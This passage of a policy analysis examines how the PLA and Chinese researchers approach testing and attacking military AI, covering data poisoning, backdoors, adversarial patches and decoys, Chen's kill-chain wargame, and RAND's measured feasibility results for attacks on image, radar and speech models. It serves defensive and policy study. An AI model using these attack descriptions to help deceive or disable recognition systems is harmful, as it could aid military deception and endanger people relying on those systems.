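A buyer could turn this into a contract rule, for example by requiring the recognizer to classify 90% of images correctly under any change within a stated limit. If attacks cause errors on 15% of the images, the recognizer fails. If a proof covers 92%, it passes, and no adaptive opponent who stays within the limit can change that result. If attacks cause errors on 5% and the proof covers only 60%, the evaluation doesn't settle whether the recognizer meets the requirement, and the buyer has to decide in advance who bears the risk.

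CROWN, one of the proof methods that Li and colleagues review, takes about a minute on one processor core to compute a lower limit on the smallest input change that could alter the output of a network with more than 10,000 neurons. But the first layer of VGG-16 alone produces about 3.2 million values. The certified CIFAR-10 model in the Tsinghua benchmark also had low accuracy on unaltered images. These proofs cover small changes to pixels, whereas a patch or a foil sticker changes some pixels completely.

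Li and colleagues also want future tests to use black-box, untargeted attacks and to combine adversarial changes with natural noise, because a real attacker seldom has full information about a model. They add that an attacker could exploit a system that makes decisions over time and across locations, which single-image tests can't show. However, they concede that black-box, untargeted attacks perform far below expectations. A test based on them may therefore miss weaknesses, so a white-box test is the safer choice for acceptance.

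Chen and colleagues propose generating test cases automatically, which would make it easier to attack a model afresh after each update. To simulate an adaptive opponent, the generator would have to learn from the defense it is attacking, but their abstract does not mention this.

The value of any such search depends on how well it is carried out. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a study of attack tests, warns that mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets can produce biased results and a false sense of security. A buyer could therefore hire an independent team, give it the full model and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and accept the model only if the team finds no working attack. Nobody can convert that result into a failure rate, but it does measure how much effort an enemy with the same access would probably need, which is closer to what a commander wants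 to know.

### What Chinese experts say about military testing

Chinese defense experts question whether the PLA is ready for demanding tests of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and people at defense companies and institutes wrote another 16. The Shanghai missile institute is among the most common affiliations.

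The experts complain that the military lacks standards for deep learning, for data and for testing intelligent weapons. Some say that tests are expensive and can be dangerous. Others point out that a full evaluation is impossible because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. The 300-trial rule has the same problem, since the tester has to choose a sample of situations and the war may not resemble it.

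Limited data makes it harder to choose a sample. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some of its military data comes from exercises that are less intense than combat. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military still keeps some data on paper. A library of test images from such sources could leave out the conditions in which a recognizer fails.

The remedies Bresnick reports include standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, better simulation methods and dedicated facilities for unmanned equipment. A standard dataset would let testers compare missiles, but developers who know the dataset could tune their models to it, as contest entrants can.

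Some experts also want every supplier to test its part thoroughly before anyone connects the parts. This is sensible but not sufficient, because if a system needs all five of its components to work and each fails 1% of the time, the system can fail almost 5% of the time. The connections between parts create further weaknesses, as when Beihang's researchers used one robot to mislead its teammates.

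Several authors also want modular weapons that the military can upgrade quickly. Rapid upgrades conflict with strict qualification because each retrained recognizer would need a new test.

Adversarial examples are a small part of this writing. Bresnick's table of concerns about trustworthy AI has eight entries on explainability and two on robustness and security, only one of which concerns adversarial examples. This may reflect how the articles were selected more than Chinese testers' priorities. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" together with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". That search would have missed the NUDT review, since it came from a computing journal and its abstract does not mention weapons. By contrast, Sun and colleagues, in their radar journal, list military use among the fields that adversarial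 examples put at serious risk.

Bresnick also warns that many of the authors are outside the PLA, and that even those inside may not know about its latest work. Because openly criticizing the PLA may harm an author's career, Bresnick counted authors' recommendations as signs of a weakness. That is reasonable, but a call for better standards doesn't show how bad the existing ones are. Bresnick did consider weak standards and testing among the most serious obstacles to China's plans for AI-enabled war.

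The RAND study covers a later period. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, mostly in journals where PLA researchers publish. They identify three areas in which PLA writers see a need for improvement: data and algorithms, officers' understanding of AI, and new vulnerabilities. The third includes the worry that an enemy could deceive PLA systems with fake signals, maps and videos, but testing is not a separate area.

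Some of the scholars in the RAND study also fear that AI will make errors unlike human ones, which users will overlook because they are hard to imagine. Testers also find such errors hard to imagine. An officer who writes test scenarios will include smoke, decoys and bad weather, but probably not a pattern that makes a classifier mistake a jeep for a traffic light. Finding that kind of error takes an automated search.

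The two studies can't show whether PLA testing improved between 2022 and 2025, because they used different journals and categories. Wang and colleagues also had only abstracts or summaries for some articles. In PLA publications, they found conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate several machines, but no published results.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Procurement notices are better evidence than articles of what the PLA is willing to pay for. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. None of the requests they describe is for a test of how well a target recognizer withstands adversarial attack.

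PLA buyers do set numerical requirements for other products. One request was for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face, at 60 degrees, with up to 97% accuracy and fewer than one "erroneous capture" in 10 million. To prove that error rate with the method above, a tester would need about 30 million trials without an error. A tester could conceivably run that many trials with stored face images, but not with printed camouflage and real vehicles.

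Some requests also deal with deliberate deception. One was for face recognition with "anti-spoofing features", and another was for detection of whether a face belongs to a live person. One buyer wanted four deepfake detection models and three benchmark datasets. Others wanted tools to stress-test encryption and to test algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The PLA is therefore familiar with the idea of paying for tests against an intelligent attacker, at least in security and cryptography.

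The requests on target recognition focus on performance. They include algorithms that help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and a system for detecting camouflaged personnel. A system that defeats ordinary camouflage, which hides people from human eyes, may still be vulnerable to a pattern designed to fool a neural network.

The Tsinghua and Beijing Jiaotong University contracts from the same two years are still the closest matches to robustness testing, but neither clearly involves attacks on a model.

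Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think many are for prototypes. Three months leaves little time for an independent team to attack a model, the developer to repair it, and the team to attack it again. But a prototype does not need to qualify for service, so the PLA could add such tests later.

The absence of robustness tests from these requests is weak evidence about whether the PLA requires them for weapons. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, and found no requests for major weapon systems. The set contains no classified documents. It ends in December 2024, so it cannot show whether later tenders ask for robustness testing. If the PLA sets such requirements for missiles or combat aircraft, they are probably in classified contracts.

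## Chinese military writing on attacking enemy AI

PLA authors write about both exploiting and repairing the weaknesses of AI. Their work on counter-intelligentization, also translated as counter-AI warfare, covers how to defeat an enemy's AI-enabled forces by attacking their data, algorithms or computing power. The name comes from "intelligentization", which Bresnick describes as the third phase of Chinese military modernization, after mechanization and "informatization" (the adoption of information technology).

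### Data, algorithms and computing power

The best-known version of the scheme appeared in May 2025 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer described it in English for Defense One that November, without giving the article's title. It was probably "关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战" ("Focusing on counter-AI operations in intelligentized warfare"), which Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie published on May 20. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, summarize that article as a call to anticipate and disrupt the algorithms of enemies such as the United States, which will rely heavily on AI. The article is probably an opinion piece and not official doctrine, because it ran on page 7, where the newspaper printed its "Military Forum" opinion articles in 2020 and 2021.

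Chinese writers already treated data, algorithms and computing power as the foundations of intelligent warfare, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*. The scheme turns these foundations into a list of targets and recommends attacking all three at once. Most of the methods that Defense One reports are older than modern AI. The table also includes unexpected maneuvers, which other PLA analysts recommend:

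| Proposal | Target | Closest known technique | Needs adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle | Data | Decoys and disguise | No |
| Junk data | Data | False reports | No |
| Corrupted examples | Data | Poisoning, if they enter the training data | No |
| Inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots | Algorithms | Adversarial examples | Yes |
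| Disrupting reward signals | Algorithms | Poisoning | No |
| Unexpected maneuvers | Algorithms | Surprise, or an adversarial policy | No |
| Strikes on data centers and links | Computing power | Bombing and cyberattack | No |
| Electromagnetic noise | Computing power | Jamming | No |

Imitating another vehicle differs from using an adversarial example, though the two are easy to confuse. A truck with the heat, radar echo and engine vibration of a tank should fool a human operator as well as a machine. Its designer needs to know how a tank appears to the sensor, but nothing about the enemy's neural network. An adversarial pattern exploits how a network processes its input, and it may look nothing like a tank to a person.

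Disrupting reward signals would work only during training or against an agent that keeps learning in the field, because an agent can usually act without rewards once its training ends.

Defense One also mentions a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks among the ways to disable an enemy's AI without destroying its hardware. The article does not name the study, and a search did not find it. "Reversal" could mean swapping the labels in training data or working out a model's contents from its answers. Of the four methods, only "adversarial attacks" clearly refers to adversarial examples.

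The idea is at least five years older than the 2025 article. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) warned in the PLA Daily article *管控好智能化风险* (roughly, "control the risks of intelligentization") that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when fed "poisonous data". They were writing about the risks of using AI, not proposing an attack.

A year later, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) went further in *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* ("beware of data risks in operational planning"). Their example is the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings, when the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance planes to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice the weight of bombs there. They predict that such deception will target machines as well as people, and that smart weapons will act foolishly on bad data the enemy releases on purpose. They urge the PLA to filter its own data and to make bad data for its enemies.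 But they define bad data as incomplete, wrongly entered, duplicated or outdated records, which can be produced without looking for a model's weak spots.

American authors have made similar proposals. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data, and Probasco's *The Data Is the Target* (2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy.

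### An AI-dependent kill chain

Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research body of the state aircraft industry, wrote the most detailed Chinese argument found here for using adversarial examples in battle. The 2022 paper starts from the American "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking whether an attack destroyed it. The total time is the sum of six steps:

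$$T = T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{fix}} + T_{\text{track}} + T_{\text{target}} + T_{\text{engage}} + T_{\text{assess}}$$

AI is supposed to shorten this sum by processing data faster than people can. Chen assumes that the enemy's computer systems are otherwise secure, so a deceptive input has to enter through a sensor, for example as a pattern or coating on the target. It can then do harm at several points:

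- **Find.** The reconnaissance system collects the altered image, fails to nominate the target and sends its resources elsewhere.
- **Fix.** The classifier can't identify the target. Chen writes that this step could then take infinitely long, so the chain would never close.
- **Track.** AI has little to do here, but the trackers keep collecting the altered data and pass it on.
- **Target.** Software that ranks targets, chooses the moment to strike or estimates civilian damage gives bad advice. Chen considers this the most damaging point of attack.
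- **Engage and assess.** The enemy misjudges the result of its strike and doesn't know whether to repeat it.

Chen concludes that the find, fix, target and assess steps would all take longer. This follows only if the attack succeeds and the enemy notices that something is wrong. If an AI classifies a decoy as a missile launcher with high confidence, the enemy could complete these steps faster than usual and strike the wrong target. A better measure of the damage would therefore include strikes on false targets as well as delays.

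### The wargame and its assumed coefficient

Chen then tested the argument in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame in which both sides fly American aircraft. The blue side attacks an airfield using satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone, an E-3 early-warning aircraft and F-35 fighters. The red side protects it with air defenses and F-22 fighters.

In the first scenario, the drone finds the target almost at once and the F-35s destroy it. In the second, the target carries adversarial examples. The drone scans the buildings, but its AI doesn't recognize them as a target. The blue commander knows from other intelligence that a target is in the area and keeps sending the drone closer. It finally identifies the target from about three nautical miles away, where red's air defenses shoot it down. The red side now knows an attack is coming, and the blue commander gives up.

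| | Without adversarial examples | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition coefficient | 1 | Random, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Mission time | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Result | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

In the game, a recognition coefficient of 1 means that blue's reconnaissance can fully detect and identify the target. For the second scenario, Chen set the coefficient to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The game did not model an adversarial pattern, a neural network or a camera image, so the deception worked because Chen assumed it would. A camouflage net or smoke screen with the same coefficient would have produced the same result. The game therefore shows what could happen if reconnaissance fails, but provides no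 evidence that adversarial examples can make it fail.

The assumed range is also very wide, from 0.9, where the target is almost as recognizable as before, to 0.1, where it has nearly disappeared. Chen reports one set of results for the whole range and doesn't specify which values the software drew. A more useful experiment would fix the coefficient at 0.9, 0.8 and so on, run the game many times at each value and look for the point at which the attack usually fails. Researchers could then compare this point with measured results from camouflage tests.

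Also writing in PLA Daily, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang (2020) argue in *更加逼真地预演战争* ("rehearsing war more realistically") that wargames are unsuited to predicting outcomes, because war is so random that one run, or even the average of many, can be far from what would really happen. They recommend running games across many scenarios and samples to explore how a complex military problem works. By that standard, Chen's game is useful for showing the consequences of a recognition failure, in which a drone that can't identify a building flies closer, gets shot down and gives away the attack.

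The choice of target exaggerates the effect. An airfield doesn't move, so an attacker with its coordinates can bomb it without using AI to recognize it. Blue lost the drone partly because its commander kept sending it closer to a defended base. Chen's account also describes the loss of only one aircraft, although the results list four. The 31 minutes are the length of a mission that blue never completed.

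A mobile missile launcher would have been a better test, because an attacker has to find it first. It might also be closer to what worries Chinese researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that some military researchers feared American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. This fear gives the PLA a strong reason to deceive American recognition software, whether or not adversarial examples are the best way to do it.

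### RAND's feasibility tests

Chen assumed that deception works, but the RAND Corporation studied how hard it is to achieve. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy hiding a valuable object from US cameras, radar and signals intelligence. They often gave the attacker advantages it would not have in war, such as full knowledge of the model.

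They first measured how much that knowledge is worth. Their target was a small network that classified CIFAR-10 photos with 73% accuracy, and the attack was the one-step FGSM:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Without all this knowledge, the attacker did only ten points worse. When the RAND team also blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy rose only to 20%. These results suggest that a digital attack on an unknown model is quite feasible. But the attacker's substitute data still came from a similar problem with small, simple pictures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary by case.

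The attack was much less effective outdoors. The team put printed patches on a Jeep Wrangler and on the ground along its route, then filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, and in digital tests the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they could still confuse the detectors at about 100 feet, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

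Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances, which would make it too large for a moving vehicle. But the 100-foot limit applies only to their camera and patches, since a stronger lens would make the pattern visible from farther away.

They also calculate that in video at 30 frames per second, even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail in one frame every 3.3 seconds. A good tracking program could connect those frames into a path. In practice, the failures would probably cluster at certain angles instead of being spread evenly.

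For radar, the team simulated a metal corner reflector one foot wide on each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but recovered to 56% after the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. A bright reflector also attracts attention and may lead the enemy to send a camera for a closer look.

The speech results give the least support to advocates of adversarial attacks. A program identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. An attack that adds calculated, barely audible noise reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which degrades the sound quality, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the calculated attack was designed for transcription software, not speaker identification. Still, lowering the sampling rate did much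 more damage and requires no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues add that newer attacks on speech systems work through the air and against unknown models, at least in quiet laboratories, and may be approaching military usefulness.

They conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller risk to the US military than academic research suggests, because cheaper methods often work better. They also expect combining sensors to help, since a printed patch does not affect radar. But a simple majority vote between sensors can fail. In the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding its earlier data on the pedestrian's movement. An adversarial pattern that made a label flicker between two classes would exploit the same flaw, even if it never hid the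 object completely.

RAND's doubts and Chen's warnings are compatible, because an attack can be unlikely to work but very damaging if it does. RAND left out decoys and other ways of creating false targets, which are a large part of the Chinese scheme. Its conclusion therefore counts against adversarial camouflage more than against counter-intelligentization as a whole. If anything, its finding that simple methods often beat sophisticated ones supports the older half of the scheme.

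### Doubts among Chinese authors

Chinese doubts about the feasibility of attacking enemy AI come mostly from engineers, such as the NUDT reviewers who found black-box, untargeted attacks disappointing and the radar researchers who object to attacks that edit finished images. They doubt particular methods and propose better ones.

A limited search found no Chinese military author who argues that attacking enemy AI is a bad idea or can't work. Such arguments may exist, since the search covered few Chinese journals. They are also unlikely to appear in newspaper opinion pieces, whose writers usually recommend new methods and seldom have to show that they work.

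The articles in PLA Daily give an indirect reason for doubt. Morris and colleagues reviewed seven May 2025 pieces on data, including the one by Kang and Li. The other authors complain of incompatible equipment, data that units don't share, and officers who rely on intuition or suffer from information overload. Attacking an enemy's algorithm requires good data about how it behaves. An army that has trouble using its own data will probably find it even harder to collect and use data about an enemy's algorithms.

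Chen expects the threat to slow the military use of AI because armies will wait to use it widely until their models are stable and robust. If the United States waits, a Chinese attack would face fewer, better-defended AI systems and more people checking their output.

### Exercises, advertisements and opinion

Defense One argues that the PLA is already putting counter-AI ideas into action. The evidence it cites is of several kinds, and a People's Daily article that Chinascope summarizes adds another example:

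| Source | Kind of evidence | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Zhurihe training base | Exercise | Decoy guns and imitation unit signatures drew the blue side's fire |
| Air force drone regiment, August 2023 | Exercise | Pilots had to tell real targets from false ones |
| Work on underwater drones, 2024 | Research | A framework for detecting and ignoring acoustic decoys |
| JX Gauss | Advertisement | Inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts |
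| Yangzhou Spark | Advertisement | Nets, coatings, smoke generators and signature simulators |
| Huaqin Technology | Advertisement | Camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | Advertisement | False target signals and radar decoy rounds |
| PLA Daily, April 2025 | Opinion | Commanders should train to recognize when their AI is wrong |
| People's Daily, January 2026 | Opinion | AI-generated decoys are one defense against AI-powered electronic warfare |

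In a night battle during the Zhurihe exercise in the Gobi Desert, the blue side seemed to have destroyed red's artillery, but it had fired at decoys and revealed its own positions. Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. Defense One writes that the decoys tricked blue's "AI-assisted targeting", but it doesn't describe what the AI did or whether people checked its choices. Good decoys might have fooled human gunners at night just as well. To isolate the effect on the AI, the PLA would have to show the same decoys to crews with and without it.

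The drone regiment's drill and the underwater research are about resisting deception. They show that the PLA expects its enemies to use decoys, as armies did long before AI.

The advertisements are evidence that such products are for sale, but not that they work or that the PLA has bought them. None of the products in the table is described as an adversarial pattern, and most belong to the scheme's older methods of disguise, false signals and smoke. A buyer might combine them with patterns like those in the camouflage experiments, but no advertisement cited here offers such a combination.

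The opinion pieces on training call for deception scenarios in simulations, so that officers can practice overruling bad AI advice and instructors can see why they overruled it. These exercises would produce useful data if the PLA recorded how often officers rejected wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones. Both rates matter because an officer who overruled everything would catch every deception but gain nothing from the AI. Defense One reports neither rate.

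### One test, two uses

Chen ends by naming two goals for future research: making one's own AI more secure and using adversarial examples to make the enemy's AI less reliable. The same robustness test can serve both goals. When engineers find a pattern that fools their own recognizer, they can repair the fault, and the pattern may also fool someone else's recognizer.

Zhao Xiangang, writing on the same PLA Daily page as Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli, proposes a "vulnerability library" (漏洞库) that would record an enemy's weak points and how they connect. Zhao's example is American network-centric warfare, not AI. One theory holds that a network's power grows with the square of the number of nodes, and another that its complexity grows with the cube. These formulas are rough analogies, but under them doubling the nodes would multiply the power by four and the complexity by eight, giving an attacker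 more to exploit. The library idea is easy to apply to AI. A record of which patterns fool which neural networks would help an army test its own recognition systems and choose patterns to use against an enemy's.

Some of what engineers learn from such a test is useful against any opponent. They get attack software and experience with printing, lighting and viewing angles, and they find out which measurements are misleading. They can also learn some of this from the company test tools described earlier.

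The pattern itself is less certain to carry over to war, because it would be a transfer attack, developed on the engineers' own model and used against the enemy's. It will work only if the enemy's model has the same weakness, and a high success rate on the engineers' model is little evidence that it does.

Published results vary widely on how well attacks work without knowledge of the target model. RAND's attacker did almost as much damage with no knowledge of the model as with full knowledge. In the Information Engineering University's radar tests, success depended heavily on which substitute model the attacker used.

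Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle from the army's own recognizer 90% of the time. Planners think there is a one-in-four chance that the enemy's model is similar enough for the pattern to work 70% of the time. Otherwise, they expect it to work 15% of the time. The expected rate is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 15%, or about 29%, less than a third of the test result. This average is misleading because every vehicle faces the same enemy model. If the army paints 100 vehicles, it should expect to hide either about 70 or about 15, and planners won't know which before the battle.

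Attackers may not know whether an adversarial pattern worked even after using it. Unlike a tester, who sees the model's answer to every image, an attacker sees only whether the enemy strikes. If no missile arrives, the pattern may have worked, or the enemy may have had other priorities. Any success may also be brief. RAND estimates that once the side using the model notices an attack, it needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and then hours to install the software update.

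The inference is much stronger if the attacker has captured the enemy's software or knows what it was built from. If both armies adapt the same public network, a weakness in one version may also be present in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise the US military to protect its training data and model parameters above all. But in their experiment, knowing only the network's design helped the attacker about as much as having only the training data, so the design is worth protecting too.

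A Chinese laboratory that found a pattern effective against a real American recognition model would have good reason not to publish it, since the United States could then retrain the model. The published experiments, nearly all on publicly available neural networks, are therefore weak evidence about any attacks the PLA is keeping for use in war.
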